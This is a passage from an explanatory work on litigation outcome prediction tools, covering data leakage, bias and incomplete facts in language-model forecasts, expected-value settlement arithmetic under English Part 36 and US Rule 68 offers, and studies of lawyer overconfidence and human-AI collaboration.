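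Another common omission is the opponent's ability to pay. If the customer has only £40,000 left for its unsecured creditors, and the supplier is the only one, a 90% chance of a £200,000 judgment is worth at most £36,000 before costs, even if the forecast is sound. Insolvency can also make a claim look stronger in the data, because a company with no money may let the claimant win by default and then pay nothing.

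### Leakage

The opposite fault occurs when a model receives information no lawyer could have had. Lera and colleagues cite the usual source for this criticism, Medvedeva and McBride (2023), for the point that many studies of legal prediction rely on material that did not exist before the ruling, including the text of the judgment and the court's findings of fact.

A judgment can reveal the outcome even after the result is deleted. Before trial, the supplier insists that the goods were sound when they left its warehouse, and the customer insists that they arrived faulty. Afterwards the judge writes that "the goods were defective on delivery". That sentence settles the disputed fact, so a model given it has little left to predict. The judge will probably also have left out details that no longer matter and cited the authorities that support the result. *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access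 to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* makes the same criticism of some high-performing academic models, because judges and their clerks often write the description of a case when they already know the outcome.

Leakage harms the client by making the lawyer trust the tool too much. An accuracy figure based on judges' findings doesn't show how the tool will perform on two conflicting witness statements. The model may also have learned to rely on phrases that judges use once they have made up their minds. If a solicitor enters the client's account in similarly confident language, the model may treat a contested allegation as an established fact.

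### Changes after the data end

A model learns from past decisions, which can quickly become a poor guide to what courts do now. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) reports Ministry of Justice figures showing that Czech courts gave sole custody to the mother in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024. Over the same period, custody awarded to both parents rose from 5.2% to 27.4%. If the decline in sole custody for mothers was steady, a tool that weighted every year equally would put the mother's chance of sole custody at about 76%, some 11 points above the 2024 rate.

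Czech law stopped distinguishing between sole, alternating and joint care on 1 January 2026, and judges now decide how the parents divide the child's time. An older model would still predict one of the categories that the court no longer uses.

A change of judge or procedure can also make a forecast out of date. If the court reassigns a case, a forecast based on the first judge's record no longer applies. The effects of procedural changes are harder to trace because the parties react to them. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the United States Supreme Court required complaints to contain enough facts to make a claim plausible. This gave defendants more reason to seek dismissal, and claimants more reason to plead carefully or not to sue. Klerman and Lee note that such selection effects have been a significant part of the debate about the decision's impact. Judges could grant motions to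 dismiss at the same rate as before even though a particular complaint had become much more likely to be dismissed.

The selection of cases for trial can even hide which side a change in the law favours. Lee and Klerman mention a version of the Priest-Klein model in which a change that favours claimants may lower their win rate at trial, if the parties estimate their cases accurately enough. A lawyer who knows that the law has changed shouldn't wait for the statistics to confirm it.

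### The account given to a language model

With a general language model, the lawyer or client supplies the facts, so the forecast also depends on how they describe the case. For example, an unpaid supplier could truthfully write either "the customer accepted the goods and won't pay" or "the customer complained about the goods within a week and won't pay" about the same dispute.

*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an account leaves out important facts. The study prepared two consultations for each of 432 Chinese civil judgments, one complete and one without the facts that decided the dispute. Ten models predicted whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. The score measures agreement with the court, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" lowers the score more than a smaller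 error does. The results for the three strongest models on complete accounts were as follows.

| Model | Incomplete account | After the model could ask questions | Complete account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

All ten models did worse with the incomplete account than with the complete one. Asking questions helped eight of them, but none matched its score with the complete account. When Zhang and colleagues gave three of the models conversations that failed to bring out the missing facts, they scored lower than with no questions at all. A long exchange with a chatbot therefore doesn't show that it has brought out the facts that decide the case.

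In a pilot study of three advanced models, only 4% to 7% of responses included an explicit warning that essential facts were missing, and 34% to 41% went straight to a prediction. Legal training reduces omissions but doesn't eliminate them. In another pilot, 16 students read about a case for two minutes and then described it from memory. The law students included 87% of the key details and the others 68%.

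The consultations were synthetic, and the cases came from a single legal system. The complete accounts also contain some leakage, because they drew on the courts' findings and the researchers used the issues the courts had named to choose the important facts. A careful lawyer's account of a live dispute would probably improve accuracy by less than the table suggests. The scores measure accuracy, not whether leaving out bad facts pushes a forecast towards the client.

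A model's answer can change with the wording even when the facts stay the same. Harašta and colleagues asked four models to divide parenting time in an invented Czech divorce, calling the parents either Adam and Eve or Parent1 and Parent2. They also added one damaging fact about one parent and ran each version 20 times. When the fact was that this parent had repeatedly hurt the other, GPT-5 nano gave the parent who did the harm an average of 2% of the parenting time if it was Adam and 22% if it was Eve. With neutral labels, the averages were 15% for the parent in Adam's position and 5% for the one in Eve's. When the damaging fact was depression, all four averages were between 45% and 49%.

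These results are exploratory and come from small or older models, and the violence example shows one of the most striking differences. The answers for Eve in that example also had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points across runs, so a lawyer who asked only once could have received an answer far from the average.

Neither experiment tested a leading question, such as "we have a strong case, don't we?", or compared the claimant's version with the defendant's. But Harašta and colleagues cite research in which the amount and order of evidence biased language models' judgments. This is a reason for caution with a client's file, which usually contains far more of the client's evidence than the opponent's.

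### New claims and past unfairness

For some claims, no past case is similar enough to be a useful guide. A program that looks for the ten most similar cases will always find ten, even if none of them is close. Lera and colleagues gave their model a measure of how close the comparable cases were, but a lawyer who sees only a final percentage can't tell a claim that courts have often rejected from one they have never considered.

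*Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* argues that a prediction tool would probably have given a very low score to the winning claim in *Elisa B. v. Superior Court*, a 2005 California Supreme Court case. Emily B. wanted child support from her former partner, Elisa, for twins Emily had conceived by artificial insemination during their relationship. The statute referred to a "mother" and a "father", and no California court had decided such a case before. The Supreme Court reasoned from earlier decisions about other unconventional families and ordered Elisa to pay.

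A low score can then be partly self-fulfilling, because lawyers decline the claim, no court hears it, and the next version of the model has no successful example to learn from. Past unfairness can persist in the same way. If courts have treated tenants with old criminal records harshly, a forecast that such a tenant will lose may be accurate. But a firm that turns the tenant away because of the forecast removes the chance that a lawyer would find a good defence. The chapter extends the argument to the common law as a whole, which needs unfamiliar cases in order to develop.

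Experienced lawyers already avoid claims that are hard to prove, even without prediction tools, and the chapter cites evidence of this. Research in 2014 and 2015, before the tools were widespread, found that American employment lawyers viewed discrimination claims unfavorably and were moving to wage claims, which were easier to prove. Even people with good discrimination claims couldn't find a lawyer. Software might sometimes help by drawing attention to profitable types of claim that lawyers had overlooked, or by identifying safe cases whose fees could support riskier ones. Whether it would increase or reduce representation for unusual claims is an open empirical question, as the chapter acknowledges.

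The reply shows that the problem is older than the software, but the concern remains. A client turned away by one pessimistic lawyer can try another, who may have learned different lessons from different cases. If both firms rely on the same product, the second lawyer may give the same opinion based on the same prediction.

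## How does a predicted chance of winning become a settlement figure?

A lawyer turns a chance of winning into money by calculating the claim's expected value, the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. The lawyer also has to account for how much the court would award and who would pay the costs, which the percentage leaves out. The client can then compare the expected value with an offer.

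### The £500,000 claim

In this example, an English claim is worth £500,000 if the claimant wins and nothing if it loses. Each side will have to spend another £80,000 to reach judgment. In England and Wales the loser usually pays most of the winner's costs, as Hogan Lovells' *Part 36* explains. The example assumes that the loser pays 65% of the winner's £80,000, or £52,000. It ignores costs already spent, although a real winner would usually recover part of those. The claimant's position, in thousands of pounds, is as follows.

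| | Claimant wins | Claimant loses |
|---|---|---|
| Award | +500 | 0 |
| Claimant's own costs | −80 | −80 |
| Payment towards the winner's costs | +52 | −52 |
| Result | +472 | −132 |

If p is the chance of winning, the chance of losing is 1 − p, so

Expected value = 472p − 132(1 − p) = 604p − 132

The claim is worth £290,800 at a 70% chance of winning and £200,200 at 55%. Each percentage point changes its value by £6,040.

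Now the defendant offers £240,000. The break-even probability is the chance of winning at which an offer is worth as much, on average, as going on. Setting 604p − 132 equal to 240 gives p = 372/604, or about 62%. The lawyer need only decide whether the chance is above or below 62%. Two lawyers who estimate it at 65% and 85% should give the same advice on these figures. A mistake near 62% also costs fairly little on average. A claimant who rejects the offer when the true chance is 60% gives up £9,600 in expected value.

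The p in this formula is the chance of a judgment for £500,000, but many tools forecast something else. Suppose a three-way model like that of Lera and colleagues gives 35% for a win, 15% for a loss and 50% for a settlement. Putting 35% into the formula would treat every settlement as a defeat and value the claim at £79,400. If the settled cases would have had the same ratio of wins to losses as the others, the right figure is 35 out of 50, or 70%. Selection effects make that assumption doubtful, so the lawyer must judge whether it is reasonable in this case.

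### What the average leaves out

The £500,000 in damages is also a forecast. If the court would award £400,000, the expected value becomes 504p − 132, and the break-even probability for the same offer rises from 62% to 74%. A lawyer can spend a long time choosing between a 65% and a 70% chance of winning when the damages are more uncertain.

The award may also vary. Suppose the claimant has a 55% chance of recovering £500,000, a 15% chance of recovering only £200,000 and a 30% chance of losing. The claimant still has a 70% chance of winning, but the expected value falls by £45,000 to £245,800.

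The claimant in the original example will end up either £472,000 better off or £132,000 worse off, not with the expected value of £290,800. Losing might close a small company. A business with £100,000 in the bank could sensibly accept £240,000 even if its lawyer put the chance of winning at 75%, which gives an expected value of £321,000. Economists call this risk aversion. An insurer with thousands of claims has much less reason to pay for certainty, which gives it an advantage in bargaining with a claimant who has only one.

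Delay and the risk of non-payment reduce the value further. If the claimant would have to wait two years, £290,800 is worth about £264,000 today at 5% a year, although interest on the award may make up some of the difference. A 10% chance that the defendant will be unable to pay either the award or the costs has a larger effect. It cuts the expected value at a 70% chance of winning to about £252,000 and raises the break-even probability to 68%. By contrast, if the claimant accepts the defendant's formal offer under the English rules, the defendant normally has to pay within 14 days.

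Some considerations don't fit into the formula. A manufacturer may pay more than a claim is worth to keep a defect out of the newspapers, or refuse a cheap settlement because two hundred other customers might then bring similar claims. A claimant may want an apology or to go on supplying the defendant. The lawyer has to ask the client about these considerations, since no tool will find them in past judgments.

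### Part 36 offers

The rules on formal offers change the settlement calculation because they can alter who pays the costs. In England and Wales, Part 36 of the Civil Procedure Rules lets either side make such an offer in writing. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Part 36 Offers to Settle*, the offer must normally set a "relevant period" of at least 21 days. If the parties settle on the offered terms within that period, the claimant gets its costs to date. If the claimant rejects a defendant's offer and then fails to win more, the court must order it to pay the defendant's costs from the end of the period, with interest, unless this would be unjust. The claimant avoids this rule if it wins more than the offer by any amount.

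In the all-or-nothing example, a Part 36 offer of £240,000 from the defendant makes almost no difference, because a claimant who wins £500,000 has beaten it and one who loses would have had to pay costs anyway. Such an offer matters when the claimant might win less than the amount offered. The next table uses the earlier case with a 15% chance of a £200,000 award. It assumes that all the further costs are incurred after the relevant period and that the defendant recovers 65% of its own. The figures are again in thousands of pounds.

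| Award | Chance | Result under the usual costs order | Result after a Part 36 offer of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 55% | 472 | 472 |
| 200 | 15% | 172 | 68 |
| 0 | 30% | −132 | −132 |
| Average | | 245.8 | 230.2 |

Under the usual costs order, continuing the case is worth slightly more than £240,000. After the Part 36 offer, it is worth slightly less, so the advice changes even though the forecast has not. A tool that gives only a chance of "winning" can't show this, because the lawyer needs to know the chance of beating the offer. An informal offer also carries some risk, because the court has to consider it when deciding costs.

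The claimant can also make a Part 36 offer. If it offers to accept £300,000, the defendant refuses, and the court awards £500,000, the court must add 10% of the award, here £50,000, unless that would be unjust. The rate falls to 5% on any part of the award above £500,000, and the addition can't exceed £75,000. Subject to the same exception, the court must also order costs on a more generous basis from the end of the relevant period, and interest on the award and those costs at up to 10% above base rate. With only the £50,000 included, the claimant's expected value becomes 654p − 132, and the break-even probability for the defendant's £240,000 offer falls from 62% to 57%. The defendant's expected bill rises by the same amount as the claimant's expected value, which gives the defendant a reason to improve its offer.

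A favourable forecast is unlikely to excuse a claimant who rejected a good offer. CPB Law's *Part 36 Offers* quotes Mr Justice Briggs's statement in *Smith v Trafford Housing Trust* (2012) that the question is whether the costs order would be unjust, not whether refusing the offer was reasonable. He called the claimant's burden "a formidable obstacle". If a solicitor advised rejection because a tool gave a 75% chance of winning, showing that the tool was good would presumably fall well short of meeting that burden.

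The claimant can still accept the offer after the relevant period if the defendant has not withdrawn it, so the solicitor can reconsider it when disclosure changes the forecast. But if each side has spent half of its £80,000 costs by then, the claimant will normally bear its own £40,000 and pay £26,000 towards the defendant's costs, which leaves £174,000 of the £240,000.

Parties can also make offers about liability alone. In *Smithstone v Tranmoor Primary School* (2026), which CPB Law describes, the Court of Appeal held that a claimant's offer to settle liability at 90:10 could trigger the Part 36 consequences. Under such an offer, the defendant pays 90% of whatever the damages turn out to be. Leaving costs aside, the defendant gains on average by accepting if the claimant has more than a 90% chance of proving full liability. The defendant can make this comparison using only a forecast of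 who will win, without predicting the award.

### Rule 68 offers

In American litigation each side usually pays its own lawyers. With the same figures in dollars, the claimant ends up with $420,000 after a win and loses $80,000 after a defeat. The expected value in thousands of dollars is therefore 500p − 80, where p is the probability of winning. At a 70% chance of winning, the expected value is $270,000. The break-even probability for an offer of $240,000 is 64%.

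Rule 68 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure can add a penalty for refusing a settlement offer. Only a party defending a claim can make an offer under the rule. The defendant must serve it at least 14 days before the trial date, and the other side then has 14 days to accept (Counsel Stack, *Rule 68*). A plaintiff who refuses and then does worse at trial can't recover its own costs from after the offer and has to pay the defendant's (Shelton, 2012). The penalty is usually small because "costs" generally include items such as court fees but not lawyers' fees, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to Rule 68*.

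Suppose each side runs up $5,000 of such costs after an offer of $240,000, and the plaintiff wins $200,000. The plaintiff loses the $5,000 it would usually have recovered and pays the defendant another $5,000. The penalty is therefore $10,000, compared with £104,000 in the English example. It can be far larger if a statute entitles a winning plaintiff to its lawyers' fees, because the plaintiff may also lose the fees incurred after the offer, as Shelton notes. An American lawyer therefore has to check the statute behind the claim before working out the break-even probability.

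In federal court, an offer that the plaintiff doesn't accept in time counts as withdrawn, according to The Federal Rule Book's *FRCP 68 Offer of Judgment*, so the plaintiff can't wait for a better forecast as an English claimant sometimes can. Roper, Donaldson and Lee (2024) found that all but six states, including Illinois and Pennsylvania among the exceptions, have a similar rule, and that some let either side make the offer. Florida does, and its rule works alongside a statute that can make one side pay the other's lawyers' fees.

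### Tools that predict the amount

A valuation tool estimates the figure that the example assumed. Its developers collect past cases with disclosed verdicts or settlements and record features of each, such as the injury, the medical bills, the court and the size of the defendant. The software then either finds the most similar cases and reports their verdict or settlement amounts, or estimates how much each feature tends to add to the amount.

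Securities class actions, in which shareholders sue a company together over misleading statements, were an early subject of settlement prediction. They suit it because a court has to approve the settlement, so the amount becomes public. In *Predicting Securities Fraud Settlements and Amounts*, McShane, Watson and colleagues (2012) separately predicted whether a federal case would settle and for how much. The change in the company's share price during the period covered by the claim helped predict whether a case would settle. The company's market value and measures of its newsworthiness helped predict the amount. The models were hierarchical, meaning they estimated differences between groups of cases, such as those in different federal circuits, while still drawing on the whole sample.

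The D&O Diary's *Predicting Securities Suit Case Outcomes* (2012) argued that such a model was needed because average settlement figures are of little help in predicting a single case, especially at the start. McShane and colleagues also found that the spread of likely results differed greatly between cases. Two claims could have the same predicted settlement but very different ranges around it, so a client would need to know the range as well as the prediction.

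The consultancy NERA later offered a model that, by the firm's own account, revises its prediction as a case proceeds. NERA's *Dynamic Litigation Analysis* gives the example of estimating how much more a case would settle for if the judge refused to dismiss it. A negotiator can use that estimate to compare the value of settling before the ruling with the value of settling after it.

Recent public tests show how hard it is to predict a sum. In *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026) used 14,575 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to predict awards for suffering and other harm that has no market price. The court sets these awards by what it considers fair, without a published formula. It had already found a violation in every case, so the systems only had to predict the amount. The researchers trained the systems on older judgments and tested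 them on 2,897 later ones.

| Forecaster | Average error per case |
|---|---|
| Decision-tree program (CatBoost) | €9,881 |
| Best general language model (Qwen3.5-9B, with step-by-step instructions) | €10,782 |
| The median past award every time | €11,006 |
| GPT-5.4, with step-by-step instructions | €16,266 |
| GPT-5.4, with plain instructions | €25,438 |

The best program's average error was €9,881, which is large given that the average award in the test set was about €11,700. It was only 10.2% smaller than the average error from giving the same answer in every case. A few big cases account for much of the error. Half of the program's forecasts were within €2,315 of the award, but in the 118 cases with awards above €50,000 it missed by about €126,000 on average, so clients with valuable claims would have received the worst forecasts.

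Some of the language models' mistakes were easy to spot. In one case with 195 applicants, Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €1.5 million, but the court awarded €7,500. The model had apparently multiplied a sum per person by the number of applicants. A lawyer who read the reasoning would probably catch the mistake, but one who saw only the figure might take it for the result of a big case.

When Pu and colleagues gave two of the systems the sums that the applicants had claimed and the court's reasoning on compensation, the systems' errors fell by about half. The reasoning comes from the judgment, so no lawyer could have it in advance. The claimed sums are available earlier, but if a tool is given a demand letter before it values the claim, part of its valuation may just follow the demand. Pu and colleagues say that their work is not meant for legal advice or for "settlement anchoring", the use of a first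 figure to pull a negotiation towards it. They also point out that several awards could be defensible on the same facts, so a forecast that missed the actual award was not necessarily unreasonable.

Tamura (2026), in *Learning Dispute Structure for Settlement Prediction in Financial ADR*, tested a narrower forecast on 10,307 complaints to Japanese financial dispute bodies. The system used each side's account of the dispute to predict whether the parties would settle, but not for how much, so even a perfect forecast would not give a client a figure to accept. It scored 0.73 on F1, a measure that combines the share of predicted settlements that were real with the share of real settlements the system identified. GPT-5 scored 0.75 when it was also given five similar cases with their results. Since 47% of the cases settled, predicting a settlement every time would score about 0.64 if F1 was calculated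 with settlement as the positive result. Tamura warns that GPT-5's training data may have included some of these public records.

### When both sides have a forecast

Most published accounts of these tools in negotiation concern American injury claims, and many come from insurers and their defence lawyers. *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements* (Rabb, 2026) reports that some claimants' firms now test their arguments on as many as 1,200 online mock jurors and use AI to analyse both sides' cases. The insurers and lawyers Rabb interviewed believe the firms do this to drive up awards and demands.

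Rabb retells a case from *JuryBall*, a book by three trial lawyers who promote the method. A victim of child sexual abuse was offered $15 million. Mock juries suggested that even a poor result at trial would be at least $77 million, and the real jury awarded $485 million. The forecast was accurate enough to support rejecting the offer, the decision the client faced, but the award was more than six times the predicted minimum. The lawyers also chose which case to include, so it may not be typical.

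PYMNTS's *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026) cites a defence lawyer who says that claimants' firms use AI to pick the cases most likely to produce a very large verdict. Michael Kelly Injury Lawyers, a claimants' firm, announced that cases once worth $3,000 to $5,000 now settle for more than $50,000 with the help of EvenUp, a platform for injury firms. The announcement promotes both businesses and gives no comparison with similar cases handled without the software.

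Settlements may be rising for reasons other than prediction tools. Land Line's *Safe miles, higher premiums* describes a US Chamber of Commerce report that put the median settlement in trucking cases at $2.15 million, ten times the figure in its previous study. The Chamber, which represents business, blamed causes including inflated medical bills, appeals to jurors' emotions and outside funding. Land Line does not list AI among them. The claim that prediction tools have pushed settlements up therefore rests mostly on the impressions of people with an interest in the answer.

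Clients also have their own forecasts. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers said that clients who consult AI come to negotiations with unrealistic expectations and second-guess their lawyers' advice more often. If each party describes the dispute to a chatbot in its own words, the two may well end up further apart than they started.

A forecast that both sides accept should have the opposite effect, at least in theory, because in Priest and Klein's model cases go to trial when the two sides' estimates are too far apart. In the £500,000 example, the defendant's expected bill in thousands of pounds is 604p + 28, because it pays £632,000 in all if it loses and is £28,000 out of pocket if it wins. When both sides use the same p, that bill is always £160,000 more than the claimant's expected value. If both put p at 70%, they could settle anywhere between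 £290,800 and £450,800.

Lera and colleagues suggest that outcome forecasts could narrow the gaps in information between litigants, but did not test this in negotiations. No published study seems to compare settlements reached with and without a shared forecast. Even parties who agree on a 70% chance of winning can disagree about the damages, or spend months arguing over the £160,000. An insurer might also refuse a reasonable sum because it expects many similar claims.

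An agreed forecast can lead a claimant to settle for too little if the defendant has private information. Suppose both sides accept a forecast of 70% based on the court file, but the defendant has an internal report that makes the claimant's real chance 90%. The defendant will happily settle at £370,800, the middle of the range, because going on would cost it £571,600 on average. The claimant will be pleased too. The shared forecast has made it easier to settle, but for about £41,000 less than the £411,600 the claimant could expect from a trial. A claimant's lawyer who suspects that such a document exists has a reason to wait for disclosure before relying on the agreed percentage.

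## Does a lawyer's judgment improve the forecast?

A lawyer can improve a forecast by adding a decisive fact that the tool never received, but frequent adjustments to a well-tested tool's forecasts are more likely to make them worse. The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from studies of lawyers forecasting without software and from experiments in which people used AI for other tasks. No published experiment seems to have tested whether practising lawyers' own predictions improve when they are given a litigation forecast.

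### How well lawyers forecast on their own

American litigators tend to be overconfident about their own cases. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked lawyers to pick a case they expected to go to trial within six to twelve months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, of doing at least that well. The researchers telephoned after the case ended and compared the result with the goal. They obtained answers both before and after the case from 481 lawyers in 44 states.

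| Lawyers | Average estimate | Met their goal |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64% | 57% |
| For civil plaintiffs | 65% | 52% |
| For civil defendants | 65% | 63% |
| Prosecutors | 73% | 67% |
| For criminal defendants | 50% | 44% |

The errors were larger at the extremes. Lawyers who put their chance of meeting their goals at 45% or less gave an average estimate of 27%, but 48% of them succeeded. Estimates between 46% and 65% were about right, and those above 65% were too high. According to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*, lawyers who were 86% to 100% confident succeeded 70% of the time. The estimates were still somewhat informative, because the most confident lawyers succeeded more often than the least confident. But success rates varied much less than the estimates did, so when a lawyer gives a very high or very low figure, the true chance is probably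 nearer the middle.

Experience made no measurable difference. Lawyers with more than ten years in practice put their chance of meeting their goals at 63% on average and met them 55% of the time, compared with 65% and 57% for the others. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers may take harder cases. Lawyers may also fail to improve their forecasts because they remember missed goals as successes. When the researchers asked afterwards, 66% of the lawyers said they had achieved their minimum goal, although only 57% had.

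The researchers also tried to reduce overconfidence by asking some of the lawyers to list reasons they might fail before estimating their chance of success. The average estimate was 64.3% with or without the list, and lawyers who wrote one were just as overconfident when their estimates were high.

These figures don't measure exactly what a prediction tool measures. The lawyers chose their own goals, so an ambitious goal could make a sound view of the case look overconfident. Most of the cases settled, and a lawyer may sensibly accept less than the original goal once new evidence appears. Many of the lawyers also dropped out after the first interview, mainly because their trials moved beyond the end of the study.

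Lawyers might be optimistic because they choose to act for the side they already believe in, rather than because they represent it. Assigning sides at random can separate these explanations. In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues randomly assigned students to sides in a simulated dispute about a road accident. The students tended to overestimate the strength of their assigned side, which led to deadlock in the negotiations. They had less at stake than lawyers with real clients, but the result shows that taking a side is enough to distort a forecast.

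### Refusing an offer and doing worse

Overconfidence can cost a client money by leading them to refuse a good offer. Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008), in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, examined 2,054 Californian cases that went to trial or arbitration after settlement talks failed. They compared each side's last proposal with the award. A party made what they call a "decision error" if it did no better than the proposal it had refused.

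| Result | Share of cases | Average award | Average last demand | Average last offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff did no better than the offer | 61.2% | $5,700 | $565,800 | $48,700 |
| Defendant did no better than the demand | 24.3% | $1,910,900 | $770,900 | $222,400 |
| Neither | 14.5% | $467,800 | $918,600 | $191,300 |

Plaintiffs made these errors more often, but defendants' errors were far more expensive, at an average of $1.14 million compared with $43,100.

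A sound decision to refuse an offer can still turn out badly, so the first row doesn't prove that plaintiffs' lawyers misjudge most of their cases. In the earlier £500,000 example, a claimant with a 70% chance of winning gains on average by refusing £240,000, but still makes a "decision error" in the 30% of such cases that it loses. Combining the three rows of Californian data gives an average award of about $536,000, an average last offer of about $112,000 and an average last demand of about $667,000. Before the costs of trial, refusing the other side's last proposal therefore left plaintiffs and defendants both better off on average, although a few very large awards may account for much of this.

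The study also leaves out every case that settled, as Kiser and colleagues point out, so it can't show how often lawyers give bad settlement advice overall. It does support the finding that experience doesn't protect lawyers from error. The error rate depended more on the type of case and on whether a judge, jury or arbitrator decided it than on the lawyers' characteristics.

Trueman, a mediator, objects that some lawyers don't define success financially, and that a number of those who made "bad" decisions by this measure would try the same cases again. That may be true of particular clients. But Kiser and colleagues report that when two earlier researchers interviewed 735 lawyers whose cases had gone to trial, only three mentioned a desire for vindication as the reason.

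### A contest between a model and legal experts

In the best-known direct contest, reported by Ruger et al., a simple statistical model predicted United States Supreme Court decisions better than legal experts did. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) describes how the same team ran it. The team trained the model on all 628 cases that the nine sitting Justices had already decided together. They also recruited 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers as experts, and 38 of these 83 had clerked for a Justice. Each expert predicted cases in their own field before oral argument and could consult anything they liked.

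The model correctly predicted the result in 51 of 68 cases. The experts were right in 101 of their 171 individual predictions. Taking the majority view in each case barely helped, since the majority was right in 40 cases and wrong in 21, and the experts were evenly split in the other seven.

The experts were slightly better than the model at predicting individual votes (68% compared with 67%), but they lost the contest largely because they misjudged Justice O'Connor, whose vote often decided divided cases. They also concentrated on a few leading precedents, whereas the model gave every past case equal weight. Large majorities of the experts said the identity of the parties and the court the case came from were unimportant, but the model relied on both. If the Court reversed as often during the contest as it did in the October 2024 Term, predicting "reverse" every time would have been right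 in about 73% of cases, almost matching the model.

The experts did better than the model on cases about judicial power, which mostly concerned narrow points of procedure. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, the question was whether a statute stopped a defendant from moving a case from state to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted that the Court would unanimously uphold the lower court, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. The answer depended on the wording of the statute and on earlier decisions, which were not among the model's inputs. There were only eight judicial power cases, so the experts' advantage might not hold in another Term. In Stiglitz's later test, the crowd of human forecasters did about as well as the model.

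The contest also doesn't show how the experts would have done if they had seen the model's predictions first. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats this as a separate question from whether the tool or the person predicts better alone. A firm buying a tool for its lawyers needs to know the answer, because the lawyers will be reading the forecasts.

### What a tool's figure does to the lawyer

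A lawyer who sees a forecast may trust it too much, drift towards it without good reason, or dismiss it too quickly.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a solicitor might see a forecast of 70% and stop looking through the disclosed emails. How much this harms the forecast depends on whether the person would have done better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same design, and an AI with the same accuracy, for two quite different tasks.

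| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 73% on both tasks, which is 18 percentage points better than people working alone on the hotel reviews and eight points worse on the birds. Participants using the AI beat 73% on the birds because they knew enough to recognise its mistakes. They fell short of 73% on the hotel reviews because they were wrong more often than right when they rejected its suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The participants were not lawyers, and nobody seems to have measured automation bias in lawyers reading litigation forecasts.

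*Anchoring* occurs when a person's estimate shifts towards a number they have seen, even if the number is irrelevant. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal technology, cites a study by researchers from Cornell and Vanderbilt universities in which anchoring and other biases influenced the decisions of 167 federal magistrate judges. A lawyer can also move towards a forecast for a sound reason, because a good forecast is evidence. Anchoring becomes a problem when the figure still influences the lawyer after they have found a fault in it. Suppose the supplier's solicitor would have estimated 45%, sees a forecast of 70%, and settles on 60%. If the solicitor then discovers that the 70% came from claims in which nobody alleged defective goods, the estimate should go back to about 45%. An anchored solicitor may go no lower than 55%. Writing down an estimate before seeing the tool's figure at least gives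 the solicitor something to go back to.

*Algorithm aversion* is reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than a person. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) studied a related belief, that a legal decision is less fair when an algorithm makes it. In two experiments, 7,651 participants judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Adding the human reviewer removed the overall gap in perceived fairness, even when the reviewer did very little, but only narrowed it among Black liberal participants.

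Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight makes a faulty algorithm look legitimate. Participants in the experiments judged other people's decisions, so the results don't show whether lawyers avoid prediction tools. But they suggest that a client may be reassured to hear that a solicitor has reviewed the forecast, however brief the review.

Some reluctance may come from unfamiliarity. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani judges into three groups. One received an AI assistant and training designed for it, another received the assistant with only general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Judges with the tailored training were more likely to adopt the assistant. It was a general assistant for trial courts, so greater use doesn't show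 that forecasts became more accurate.

### People working with AI

Across many kinds of work, people usually do better with AI than without it, but often worse than the AI would have done alone. Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People using AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' g). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of those without it. But people using AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI working alone.

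The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people did, the combination was 0.46 above the people alone. When the AI did, the combination was 0.54 below the AI alone but 0.74 above the people alone. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a supervising lawyer does with a forecast.

The same team has since repeated the review for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. The pattern is similar. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from a much smaller group of experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI by itself. AI agents carried out the search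 and extracted the data, and the team checked only small samples by hand.

The newer review is more relevant to a lawyer who asks a chatbot for a percentage. It excludes simple predictive models, so the 2024 review is more useful to a lawyer using a statistical product such as Pre/Dicta. Neither review gives a number that a law firm can apply to its own work, because results varied widely between experiments and the participants included students and online workers as well as professionals.

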